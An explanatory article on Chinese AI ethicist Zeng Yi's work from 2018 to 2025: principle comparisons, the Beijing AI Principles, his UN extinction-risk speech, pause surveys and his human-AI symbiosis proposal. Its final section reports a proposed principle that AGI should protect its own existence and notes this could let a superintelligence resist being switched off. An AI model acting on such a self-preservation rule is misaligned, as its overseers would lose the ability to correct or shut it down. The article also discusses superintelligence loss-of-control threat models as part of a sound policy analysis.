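# Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics and safety in China, 2018 to 2025

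## Zeng Yi and the AI principles he compared and drafted

Zeng Yi (曾毅) is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing, where he builds AI systems and works on AI ethics and governance. In English he publishes as Yi Zeng, a name he shares with another AI safety researcher, formerly at Virginia Tech. His technical field is brain-inspired AI, which models software on mechanisms of the brain. For example, his team has used a mirror test to look for self-perception in robots, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Frontiers and Futures of AI and Robotics*.

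Zeng was a fellow at the Berggruen Institute from 2018 to 2020, and its profile from that time, *Yi Zeng*, lists his other posts. He was deputy director of CASIA's research centre for brain-inspired intelligence, directed the centre for AI ethics and governance at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and sat on the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. He later founded several research bodies.

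Several terms recur in Zeng's work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence, abbreviated ASI in some of his papers, is AI that surpasses humans in all aspects of intelligence. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human intentions and values. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally irreversible catastrophe. AI principles, the subject of his early work on ethics, are short published lists of values and duties for developing, using and governing AI.

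### Comparing 27 sets of principles

By 2018 companies, governments and learned societies had published so many lists of AI principles that it was hard to tell how far they agreed. Zeng, Lu and Huangfu (2018) collected 27 of them in *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* and measured how much they had in common. The project (LAIP) also has a website where readers can search the texts and compare them side by side.

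Thirteen of the lists came from universities, non-profits and other non-governmental bodies, four from governments and ten from industry. The lists included the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, an AI code from the British House of Lords, and Google's principles. The team left out technical standards and older rules for robots. They took the item headings from each document, plus any comments needed to understand them.

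They then fixed ten topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability, and AGI/ASI. The team chose keywords for each topic by hand, such as "validation", "test" and "human control" for safety. Because two drafters may use different words for the same thing, the team expanded the lists with word2vec, which represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers learned from the contexts in which the word occurs. These vectors were learned from news text, and words with similar uses have vectors that point in similar directions. For each keyword, the team ranked other words by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. They cut each list at the first word whose meaning had clearly drifted. For "fairness", this added "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness".

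The main score, coverage, is the number of topics a document mentions divided by ten. A topic counts if any of its keywords appears even once. A separate ranking is based on the keywords themselves, so a document that discusses a few topics at length can rank high.

The principles of SAP, the German software company, ranked 10th by keywords but only joint 14th by topics. They ranked higher by keywords because they focus on collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety, and lower by topics because they appeared to miss three of the ten (sharing, accountability and AGI/ASI). Another document that covered eight topics ranked joint 7th, so mentioning one of the missing topics would have moved SAP up seven places, and such small differences in coverage are weak grounds for ranking one document above another.

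The comparison by type of publisher is more interesting, but the evidence for it is also weak. Companies wrote more about collaboration and less about security and privacy. Governments wrote more about security, and significantly less than academia about accountability. Zeng and his co-authors guess that companies may avoid privacy and security because these subjects are sensitive for them, but the study doesn't test this. The paper marks a difference as significant when chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. Ten topics and three kinds of publisher allow thirty comparisons, so one or two of the differences marked significant could be due to chance. The government average is also based on only four documents.

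Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that counting words misses differences in meaning. "Race" in the Asilomar principles means an arms race and belongs under collaboration, but in a trade union's list it means skin colour and belongs under fairness. "Self-improvement" is a danger when an AI system does it and a duty when a researcher does. They add that a low score may reflect a choice of emphasis rather than neglect. The score also ignores what a document asserts, so a company that mentioned superintelligence only to dismiss it would get the same point as one with a plan for it. Nor do the topic scores show that two lists in the sample disagree about the standing of machines. The engineering association IEEE wanted AI "always" subordinate to human judgment, while the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence set conditions under which an AI could become a member "or a quasi-member" of society.

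Results also depend on how finely the topics are divided. In 2018, one document covered all ten topics. By October 2020, the collection had grown to at least 76 documents, and Zeng reported in *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society* that none covered more than 70% of a finer set of topics. Both times he concluded that the lists complement one another and that nobody should adopt any one of them as complete.

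One of the 27 lists was Zeng's own. The paper places the "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles" under academia and non-profits and credits them to a "HAIP Initiative", with a web address on a CASIA server. *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a list of publications that Zeng's research centre maintains, names him as the author. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report by MERICS, a German think tank on China, also credits him with leading the work. The 2018 paper does not mention the connection. One document in 27 can hardly have affected the averages, and Zeng's tied for only 7th place by topics and came 16th by keywords. The omission matters more for the paper's closing advice.

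The advice has three parts. Academia and industry should give more weight to safety, and drafters should plan for AGI and superintelligence over the long term. Drafters should also move from "human-centered" to "harmonious" principles, which would consider humans and future AI together as "cognitive living systems". Only the recommendation on AGI and superintelligence follows directly from the count, since most of the 27 lists mentioned neither. The authors assert that many AI companies have not taken safety seriously, but the differences they discuss between publishers concern other topics. Harmony, the central idea of the list Zeng had written himself, was not among the ten topics, so the count could not have supported that recommendation.

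### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released on 25 May 2019. The document contains 15 short principles in three groups.

| Group | Principle | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good | Benefit to society, all mankind and the environment |
| | For Humanity | Service to humanity; respect for privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights |
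| | Be Responsible | Concrete action against ethical, legal and social risks |
| | Control Risks | Robust, reliable and controllable systems |
| | Be Ethical | Fairness, transparency and accountability by design |
| | Be Diverse and Inclusive | Benefit to as many people as possible, above all those easily neglected |
| | Open and Share | Open platforms; no data or platform monopolies |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly | Enough knowledge among users to avoid misuse |
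| | Informed-consent | Consent of those affected; ways to revoke data and services |
| | Education and Training | Help for people in adapting to AI |
| Governance | Optimizing Employment | Caution over applications with huge effects on jobs |
| | Harmony and Cooperation | Cooperation across fields, sectors and regions; no "malicious AI race" |
| | Adaptation and Moderation | Revision of rules as AI develops |
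| | Subdivision and Implementation | Detailed guidelines for particular fields |
| | Long-term Planning | Research on the risks of AGI and superintelligence |

The Control Risks item corresponds to the 2018 advice on safety. It requires developers to keep improving the maturity, robustness, reliability and controllability of their systems, and to protect the data, the system itself and the surroundings in which it operates. The inclusion of controllability is notable because a system can be reliable at a task and still be hard for people to stop or redirect. But the item sets no standard that a system must meet before release, and it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking.

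Long-term Planning corresponds even more closely to the earlier paper. It encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence", along with "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature. This was unusual for a document with state backing in 2019. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, singled it out as a point on which the Beijing text was more substantive than the AI principles published days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But the wording is weak, since research "should be encouraged" and designs "should be considered", and the item contains nothing about extinction or about stopping.

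Of the paper's ideas, harmony changed most in the Beijing principles. The 2018 paper proposed considering humans and future AI together as living systems. The Beijing text keeps a human-centred item, For Humanity, which requires AI to serve people and conform to their values. Its item on harmony is mostly about cooperation among human institutions, which are to face the effects of AI together in a spirit of "Optimizing Symbiosis". In an essay for the British foundation Nesta, Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, reported Zeng's explanation that the phrase refers to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together without competing. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023) extended the idea to a society of at least nine kinds of natural and artificial life. Readers in 2019 who did not already know Zeng's work would have seen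 little of this in the Beijing text.

The same item contains the clause against a "malicious AI race". The Asilomar principles already included an item on avoiding races, which Zeng's team had classed under collaboration, and the Beijing text also places the idea there. Without a definition of "malicious", any company or government can claim that its own haste is harmless, and MERICS notes that China's declared aim is to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

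Some of this probably comes from the 2018 paper, though how much is uncertain. Zeng led both pieces of work, and they overlap closely on long-term planning. But BAAI also consulted universities and companies on the text, so any item may have other sources too.

Tsinghua University, Peking University, CASIA, the academy's Institute of Computing Technology and an industry alliance called AITISA endorsed the principles the day they were released. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent took part through an alliance, as Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for intl cooperation* (2019) reports, although some accounts, including TechNode's, less accurately list them as endorsers. Zeng told Xinhua that the principles showed a willingness to open a dialogue with the rest of the world.

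### The national principles of June 2019

On 17 June 2019, about three weeks later, the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance issued a separate document with eight principles. Under these principles, AI should live in harmony with people, treat them fairly, spread its benefits widely, protect their private data, and stay safe and under control. Developers and users should share responsibility for it, countries and disciplines should work together on it, and the rules should keep pace with the technology, an approach the document calls "agile governance". New America's *Translation* (2019) gives the full text and lists the committee's seven members. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee, and its members included Zeng and Yin Qi of Megvii, a company that makes facial recognition systems.

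Zeng helped write both documents, and websites sometimes mix them up. You On AI's *The Beijing AI Principles*, for example, gives the correct date and publisher for the Beijing document but lists the eight national principles as its content. This hides what was most distinctive in the Beijing text, because the national document doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, only future risks from "increasingly advanced AI", and has no clause on a race. The national document carries more authority, however, and MERICS called it the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to that time. It also calls for an accountability mechanism that would specify the duties of developers, users and beneficiaries.

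### Vagueness, enforcement and surveillance

Critics soon objected that the Beijing principles were too vague to bind anyone, that nobody would enforce them, and that some of the organisations behind them were building surveillance tools. Each objection needs different evidence, and some are stronger than others.

TechNode found the principles vague, calling them "yet another list of feel-good sentiments", though it thought the drafters were sincere and made the same complaint about such lists everywhere. The wording supports this criticism. Developers should give risks "sufficient" consideration and set up "reasonable" mechanisms for withdrawal, but no item sets a standard for either. The drafters partly concede the point, since the item Subdivision and Implementation calls for more specific rules.

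The item on consent led Zeng to a specific, unsolved engineering problem. In *Responsible Facial Recognition and Beyond*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2019) considered what happens when people withdraw permission to use their faces. Deleting a photograph from a database is easy, but they wrote that the bottleneck is removing its influence from a model already trained on it and retraining that model as efficiently as possible.

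The principles had no enforcement for at least several years after 2019, and the steps towards it came through the national document. In September 2021 the same committee issued Ethical Norms with six basic and 18 specific requirements. The science ministry (科技部), in its notice *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), presented them as a way of putting the national principles into effect and described them as guidance for companies and individuals who manage, develop, supply or use AI. China started a pilot programme for the ethics review of AI only in 2026, according to China Daily's *Pilot AI boundaries leave room for innovation* (2026).

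The most serious charge concerns surveillance, and MERICS documents it in detail. Megvii was a founding member of BAAI, the institute that published the Beijing principles. MERICS names it among several firms associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. Alibaba, one of the companies in the endorsing alliance, had developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs, the mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in western China, where the authorities were holding at least a million Muslims in camps. This work is hard to reconcile with an item that forbids using AI to harm human beings. In MERICS's reading, the Communist Party ranks political security above individual rights, so its leaders see no contradiction, and companies that sell to the police have little incentive to look for one. MERICS does not conclude that the ethical concern was fake.

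Zeng and his co-authors opposed using face and emotion recognition on pupils in classrooms, but they counted the tracking of criminals, and even the identification of jaywalkers, among the technology's benefits. They argued that points on a face do not reveal what a student feels, that students would learn to act for the camera, and that teachers would study statistics instead of children. They based this case on Confucius's saying that one should not do to others what one would not want done to oneself. In the same paper, they warned that surveillance can infringe on freedom if "improperly deployed", discussed racial bias at length with American examples, and cited research in which a person's walk revealed their ethnic origin. They did not mention Xinjiang. As a professor who advises a ministry, Zeng may have had reasons for silence that outsiders cannot weigh, but nothing in the paper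 answers the charge.

Zeng gave his fullest reply on practice in an interview with the science writer Hepeng Jia (Jia (2020), *Yi Zeng*). Asked whether AI research should pass through ethics boards as medical research does, he favoured ethics committees that would serve universities and industry, with members working directly with technical teams. He also called for a mechanism to evaluate AI services for safety and security before deployment, because he said industry was using many unreliable models. He wanted to combine bottom-up self-regulation with top-down design and execution by government. He thought part of the trouble was that nearly all AI engineers had little training in ethics, and he had started a course at his academy's university in 2018 to change that. This is a sensible answer to the complaint about missing enforcement, but it offers much less to someone who worries about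 the government itself, because the government would be the enforcer.

Zeng and researchers at Cambridge and elsewhere address politics more directly in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020). They name the tracking of Uighurs among the controversial uses of AI that feed mistrust between countries, but argue that misunderstanding accounts for more of this mistrust than people often suppose. On privacy, they point out that Chinese authorities had banned over 100 apps for misusing personal data. They answer the objection that powerful states and companies can ignore principles with cases in which outside pressure worked. Arms control experts helped the United States and Russia cooperate during the Cold War, and after thousands of employees protested, Google announced that it would not renew a Pentagon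 contract.

The Google case shows that a company can yield to pressure from its staff and the public, but it is less clear that this would happen where critics have little freedom to organise. The app bans are even weaker evidence, because Chinese rules on personal data date from 2017 and 2018, before either set of AI principles. MERICS also observes that such rules restrain companies but leave the state almost free to collect what it wants.

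ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also claim that people can agree on practical norms without sharing the philosophy behind them, which fits Zeng's project more closely. LAIP looks like the natural place to test this. Younas, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used its collection, by then more than 100 documents, in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (2025) and reported "deep ethical convergence despite cultural diversity" on ten themes, including fairness, privacy, safety and human dignity. This result came from an "interpretive reading" of LAIP's keyword scheme, and the study contains no count of how many documents from each culture mention each theme. The scheme also began as a list of topics that Zeng's team had picked because the documents had them in common, so some convergence was built in.

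Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the documents agree, though they may well agree on a great deal. Younas accepts that fairness can mean equity in Western thought about rights, social harmony in Confucian thought and divine justice in Islamic law. In the 2018 keyword list, "justice" counts towards fairness, "equity" counts towards sharing, and "harmony" does not appear.

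## The extinction warning and the call for a pause

The Beijing AI Principles of 2019 called only for research into the risks of superintelligence. In March 2023 Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May he signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and on 18 July he repeated that warning to the UN Security Council.

### The Security Council briefing

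The meeting, held under Britain's presidency, was the Council's first debate on AI. The two outside speakers were Zeng and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Zeng's speech, which he introduced as his personal view, is in the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). His research centre at CASIA also published the speech, with slightly different wording, as *AI for the good of international peace and security*.

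Much of the speech was about good uses of AI, such as spotting disinformation and defending computer networks. The case for extinction risk took only a few sentences and consisted of three claims, one about what current AI lacks, one about the near term and one about superintelligence.

Zeng began with current AI, including generative AI. He said it processes information without real understanding, so people cannot trust it as a responsible agent in making decisions. He concluded that AI should not make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries, and that chatbots should not write "I think", because there is no "I" in the model. Two months earlier he had explained the point about the "I" to Shen Qiusha of the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* (2023). He argued that a model with no concept of itself cannot tell itself from others, so it cannot take another person's point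 of view or feel empathy. He said that when a chatbot asks an unhappy user how it might cheer them up, it has only linked pieces of text.

The inference from "does not understand" to "cannot be trusted" is open to objection. People rely on autopilots and blood tests, which understand nothing, because somebody has measured how often they fail. Clark, who compared AI developers in his speech to people building engines without understanding combustion, also proposed testing the systems, much as employers test people for critical jobs. Zeng's argument about responsibility is stronger. He told *Wen Hui Bao* that AI cannot bear responsibility for a decision, and that would remain true however well a model performed. But this is a reason to keep a human answerable for the decision, without showing that the model's advice is bad.

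For the near term, he claimed that people have found no way to protect themselves if AI exploits human weaknesses. He added that an AI that did so "would not even know what we mean by humans, death and life". For Zeng, this lack of understanding is not reassuring, because a system can do harm without knowing what harm is. In the UN record, the lack of protection is a reason for both near-term and long-term extinction risk, but in his centre's text it is a reason only for the short-term risk, which makes the argument clearer.

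Zeng gave no probability of extinction and did not fully explain how AI that exploits human weaknesses would cause it. Fraud and propaganda do not kill everyone, and neither do most wars. The most plausible route in the speech involves diplomacy and weapons. He warned that AI negotiators could amplify deception and distrust between countries until the risks became catastrophic. That could plausibly lead to a terrible war, but extinction would take further steps that he did not describe. Governments could also block much of this route by keeping AI out of diplomatic and weapons roles, as he recommended.

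Discussing the long term, Zeng said that people had given superintelligence no "practical reasons why it should protect humankind" and that a solution might take decades to find. He suggested that people may first have to change how they treat each other and other species, an idea he later built into a proposal about shared values.

The speech doesn't explain why a superintelligence with no reason to protect people would harm them, but Zeng later gave a partial explanation. MIRI, an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, quotes a March 2024 interview with him in its memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In the interview, Zeng said that superintelligence will see humans as humans see ants, and that many people expect it to compete with humans for resources. Builders destroy ants' nests without malice, so indifference could be enough to cause harm.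 In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), he also described how small differences between a superintelligence's goals and human values could grow into catastrophe because the system is so capable.

Both routes assume a superintelligence that acts on goals of its own. Zeng treats this as part of the concept. He told the interviewer that people regard superintelligence as a "life-like entity" that would develop its own consciousness. Anyone who expects even very capable AI to remain a tool will reject the argument on this point. But the long-term claim does not depend on Zeng's low opinion of current AI, so a reader who thinks today's models understand things can still accept it.

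The underlying disagreement is about the burden of proof. At the same meeting, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister proposed a treaty if "credible evidence emerges" of an existential risk. For Zeng, the absence of a known protection is already reason to act. In April 2026, on a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders, he again said that there was neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, according to MIRI. His approach is better if a solution takes decades and superintelligence might arrive sooner, because conclusive evidence could come too late to act on. But it doesn't show how large the risk is, and the same reasoning could justify stopping almost any technology not yet shown to be safe.

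Many people in the field rejected the premise that AI threatens humanity. The day after the briefing, Taylor (2023) reported in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'* that over 1,300 people had signed a letter calling AI a force for good and not a threat. Zeng would not have accepted a choice between the two, because he had told the Council that he was there to speak about AI as "a force for good".

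### Nuclear weapons

Zeng's firmest demand was that humans should always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it. He wanted human control over all AI-enabled weapons to be "adequate, effective and responsible", and he gave cognitive overload as an example of how it can fail. With that example he anticipated the objection that an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation has little real control. But he did not say how much time or information an officer would need, or how one nuclear power could check another's arrangements.

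This is also the part of the speech that governments have come closest to adopting. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, as MIRI notes. After Xi met Donald Trump in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. This evidence does not show that Zeng influenced either agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had urged the same principle on nuclear weapons earlier in the 2023 meeting, and the idea appeals to any leader who wants to keep control of an arsenal.

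Zeng also proposed that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security. He thought experts would reach a consensus more easily than diplomats and could then help Council members decide. His proposal was separate from the advisory board on AI that Guterres announced that day.

### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the pause letter in March 2023. It asked for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Zeng was one of more than a thousand early signatories. The South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others* reported support from other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong.

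The second statement, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety released on 30 May 2023, calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 370 experts and industry figures had signed by the next day, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023). The three Chinese signatories were Zeng and two Tsinghua University researchers, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan. The Center for AI Safety lists Zeng with his CASIA post, so the signatory is not the other Yi Zeng.

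The letter calls for a pause of a minimum length on training above a set threshold, but a person could sign it out of worry about disinformation or jobs, without expecting extinction. The sentence warns of extinction but calls for no particular action, so the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind could sign it and continue training. The American blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, recalls signing the sentence after declining to sign the letter, which he thought deeply flawed. By signing both, Zeng endorsed the extinction warning and at least a temporary slowdown.

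The reasons Zeng gave *Wen Hui Bao* for supporting the pause were mostly about preparation. He said companies were rushing to build large models, few were explaining how they would prevent harm, and generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. He thought six months was too short to think the risks through and guard against them, but much better than no preparation. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change and possibly more urgent.

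The same newspaper page carried two objections. Liang Zheng, who studies AI governance at Tsinghua, argued that societies have usually made new technologies safe while using them. Cars had brakes before they went on mass sale, but airbags came more than a century after the car's invention. Liang admitted that AI was developing unusually fast. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak about the dangers, thought the risk was serious and fairly close but called the idea of stopping development too naive. Hinton's objection is harder for Zeng to answer because Hinton accepts the danger. In the interview, Zeng did not explain how anyone would verify that the laboratories had stopped, or what they would have to achieve before starting again.

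A third statement, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, followed on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The proposed ban has no fixed length and would not apply to ordinary AI development.

It is unconfirmed whether Zeng signed the statement. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter names the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao as a signatory, and Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Neither mentions Zeng, nor does the long list of notable names in the institute's press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. MIRI's memo of July 2026 lists his two 2023 signatures but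 no later one. An anonymous blog post, ovi616 (2025), *Over 1,000 Public Figures Sign Petition*, quotes him in support of the appeal but does not say that he signed. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures, so his absence from press lists is weak evidence that he did not sign.

Zeng clearly shares the statement's first condition, since he has said repeatedly that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe. But in comments on the statement that China Daily published in February 2026, he spoke of slowing down "a bit" and did not call for a ban. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst quoted by Mowshowitz, did not see how existing research could continue in practice under a rule of "until proven safe", and feared that enforcing the rule would take a global body with unchecked power. Zeng is less likely to share that fear, because he wants an international institution to coordinate AI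 governance.

### What people in China thought of the pause

Within days of the pause letter, Zeng and three colleagues surveyed people in China about its proposal with an anonymous online questionnaire, which had 566 responses by 4 April. They published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), a joint project of his CASIA research centre and the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI), which he founded.

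Of these, 27.39% backed the pause in the letter and another 5.65% wanted six months without any research on large models, while 30.57% opposed a pause and 29.51% thought it would not work. Supporters of some kind of pause therefore outnumbered opponents by 33.04% to 30.57%, a difference of 14 people. This lead depends on how one counts the people who thought a pause would not work. Someone can want a pause and also expect it to fail, but these were separate answers in the report.

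Among people who worked on large models, 45.71% opposed the pause and more than 24% supported it. Across the whole sample, supporters worried that the models were opaque, that people might lose control of them or misuse them, and that they could threaten human existence. Some opponents thought the benefits outweighed the harm, while others thought that stopping was impossible or that the models were overrated. One respondent called the appeal "just a show".

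The team also asked whether ethics, safety and governance frameworks should be mandatory for every large model used in social services, and 90.81% of respondents said yes. Even among opponents of the pause, 82.66% agreed. The team concludes that respondents saw such frameworks as the key to the problem. The answers do not establish this, because the question did not specify a framework's requirements or drawbacks. Fewer respondents would probably have supported a rule that delayed a product by a year.

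In April 2024, Corvino and Li asked 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities a similar question (*Survey*, 2024). They recruited the students through online platforms open only to members of each university and paid them small sums. They compared the results with two American polls.

| Survey | Respondents | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng's team, 2023 | 566 people in China, online | Six months or more without training systems stronger than GPT-4 | 27.39% | 30.57%, and 29.51% thought it would not work |
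| Corvino and Li, 2024 | 1,028 students at two elite universities | Six months or more worldwide without developing large-scale AI systems | 35.16% | 43.29% |
| YouGov, 2023 | US adults | A pause on certain kinds of AI development | 58–61% | 19–23% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023 | US adults | Much the same as YouGov | 51% | 25% |

The surveys differ in too many ways to show that Americans want a pause and the Chinese don't. The American polls covered adults in general, while the students were a young elite and most of Zeng's respondents already used large models. The American pollsters also told people that technology leaders had signed the letter, which may have raised support. YouGov said more than 1,000 had signed, while Rethink Priorities said "some" had and found less support. The students answered a year after the Americans, and AI had progressed rapidly in between.

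Some real difference in attitude is still likely. Corvino and Li cite a 2022 survey by the polling company Ipsos in which 78% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. They acknowledge that fear of the authorities may also affect answers in China, but think it mattered most for their questions on government regulation and cooperation with the United States.

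### The survey on "Strong AI"

Zeng had asked about extinction more directly in a survey two years before the pause letter. His team collected 1,049 questionnaires from May to July 2021, of which 1,032 were valid. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, by Zeng and Sun, reported the results in 2023, using "Strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence. Of the respondents, 68.41% thought Strong AI would pose an existential risk to humans, and 77.13% thought people should develop it anyway.

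If everyone answered both questions, at least about 45.5% of the sample held both views (68.41 + 77.13 − 100). Respondents could skip questions, so the true minimum may be slightly different. The two views are compatible because the survey did not ask how likely the catastrophe was. A person who put the chance at one in a thousand could answer yes to the risk and still want the benefits. Respondents most often named productivity as the benefit and loss of control as the danger. About 69% expected that such AI could coexist harmoniously with humans (the report gives both 68.99% and 68.51%).

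Only 17.32% of the students Corvino and Li surveyed agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, a far smaller share than in Zeng and Sun's survey, but the two surveys asked different questions. Corvino and Li asked how worried students were about AI in general, while Zeng and Sun asked people to suppose that Strong AI existed. Only half of the students expected AI ever to become more intelligent than humans, and the rest had little reason to worry about that.

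Corvino and Li also misread one of the 2021 results. They report that around 90% of respondents expected Strong AI to appear only after 2120. The figure, 89.08%, is the combined share of respondents who chose "after 2120" or any earlier date, and the most popular date was 2050. The mistake is understandable because Zeng and Sun's summary is confusing, but it makes the respondents look much less concerned about the near future than they were.

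Neither of Zeng's surveys represents China's population. Both used online questionnaires that anyone who came across them could answer. In 2021 the team spread the link partly through their own contacts on the messaging app WeChat, and 29% of respondents worked in AI. A larger sample would not have fixed this, because people who see and answer a survey about AI differ from those who don't. Some of the subgroups were also small. The finding that scholars in the humanities and social sciences were the least supportive of developing Strong AI, at 63.64%, comes from about 55 people.

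Zeng and Sun argue that preventing Strong AI would go against the views of most respondents, though they also insist that nobody should ignore the existential risk. The survey is weak support for their argument against prevention, because a majority in a self-selected sample is poor evidence of what the public wants and no evidence of whether the technology would be safe.

### Asking for a pause while building brain-inspired AI

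Zeng also directs CASIA's Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, and brain-inspired research is one possible path to general intelligence. He can therefore appear to be asking his competitors to stop while he continues his own work.

The pause letter covered systems more powerful than GPT-4, so Zeng did not break its terms by continuing to study the mechanisms of the brain on smaller systems. The extinction argument is harder to reconcile with his research. If superintelligence is dangerous because nobody has given it a reason to protect people, it is dangerous whoever builds it and however it is designed.

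Zeng does not seem to have answered this charge directly, but two of his interviews suggest how he might. In 2023 he told *Wen Hui Bao* that large models lack a self and therefore cannot have empathy. In an interview that *China Daily* excerpted in 2026, he told Peng Fei, a commentator at *People's Daily*, that AI is usually taught values by having people rate a model's answers and training it to favour the ones they prefer, and that this would probably fail with superintelligence. Ideally, he said, superintelligence would develop empathy, altruism and moral intuition of its own. On this view, work on machines with a sense of self is a way of making advanced AI safe, while companies that only build bigger language models are making AI more powerful without giving it empathy.

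This defence is weak because a sense of self could also make AI more dangerous. A system that can tell itself from others may come to put its own interests first, and Zeng himself expects a conscious superintelligence to be harder to control. Some of the distinguished scientists in his 2021 survey gave self-awareness as one reason they feared Strong AI. Humans have both a sense of self and empathy, but they still treat one another and other species badly, as Zeng pointed out to the Security Council.

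In 2026, Zeng asked for slower development with safety first, not a permanent stop, which would allow the research to continue. This position is consistent as long as his own laboratory accepts the delays he asks of others.

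## Values shared between humans and superintelligence

Zeng proposes symbiosis, a society in which humans and advanced AI live together and owe each other duties, to address the problem that superintelligence has no reason to protect people. In human-centred AI, by contrast, people set the goals and the machine serves them. Zeng called for "harmonious" principles in place of human-centred ones as early as 2018. In *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, he and two colleagues at CLAI set out what each side would owe the other. The journal *AI and Ethics* published a version in 2025.

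### Duties on both sides

The drafters expect that humans will probably cease to be the most intelligent beings. They describe today's AI as "machine intelligence", a lifeless tool, but say that AGI and superintelligence "have life" and that people therefore have obligations to them. They do not explain what would make such a system alive. They want designers to work towards artificial consciousness because they think a conscious system would understand its situation and so make safer decisions.

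Eleven principles apply to AGI and superintelligence, six to humans and five to both. Many of the separate duties can be paired.

| Subject | Duty of humans | Duty of AGI and superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Not to threaten these AIs as a group for human benefit, unless they pose an extreme existential risk | To protect their own existence without endangering others, unless a legal decision goes against them |
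| Harm | To check and verify the systems they create | Not to harm humans or stand by while humans come to harm |
| Empathy | Not to treat other kinds of life as humans would not want to be treated | To match or surpass humans in empathy and altruism |
| Privacy | To respect the privacy of AI that poses no actual challenge to human safety | To use private information only with explicit consent |
| Law | To write laws for a society with several kinds of member | To comply with laws and other constraints |

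Under the shared principles, humans and AI should respect each other's autonomy and write their society's laws together. The more intelligent party has the greater duty to make itself understood.

Some of these rules would make an AI harder to control. A superintelligence with a duty to protect its existence could resist an operator who wanted to switch it off on suspicion, as long as its resistance endangered nobody. The privacy rule is circular, because people might have to look inside an AI to learn whether it was safe enough to deserve privacy.

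The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report Zeng co-led, is more cautious. It recommends that people keep the ability to take over, roll back or shut down a system where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. But the report does not claim to represent any individual's position, so it is not evidence that Zeng has given up the survival rule.

The 2023 text also argues that superintelligence will probably surpass humans in empathy and altruism because, by definition, it surpasses them in every cognitive ability. This reasoning is doubtful, since a system that outdid people at science and strategy but cared about nobody would fall outside the definition and still be dangerous. Zeng sounded less sure by February 2026, when he spoke in China Daily of the hope that superintelligence would be "super-altruistic" and asked what would happen if it were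 "super-malevolent".

### Super co-alignment

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) turned this vision into a research plan but did not test it. Super co-alignment means that humans and superintelligence shape their common values together.

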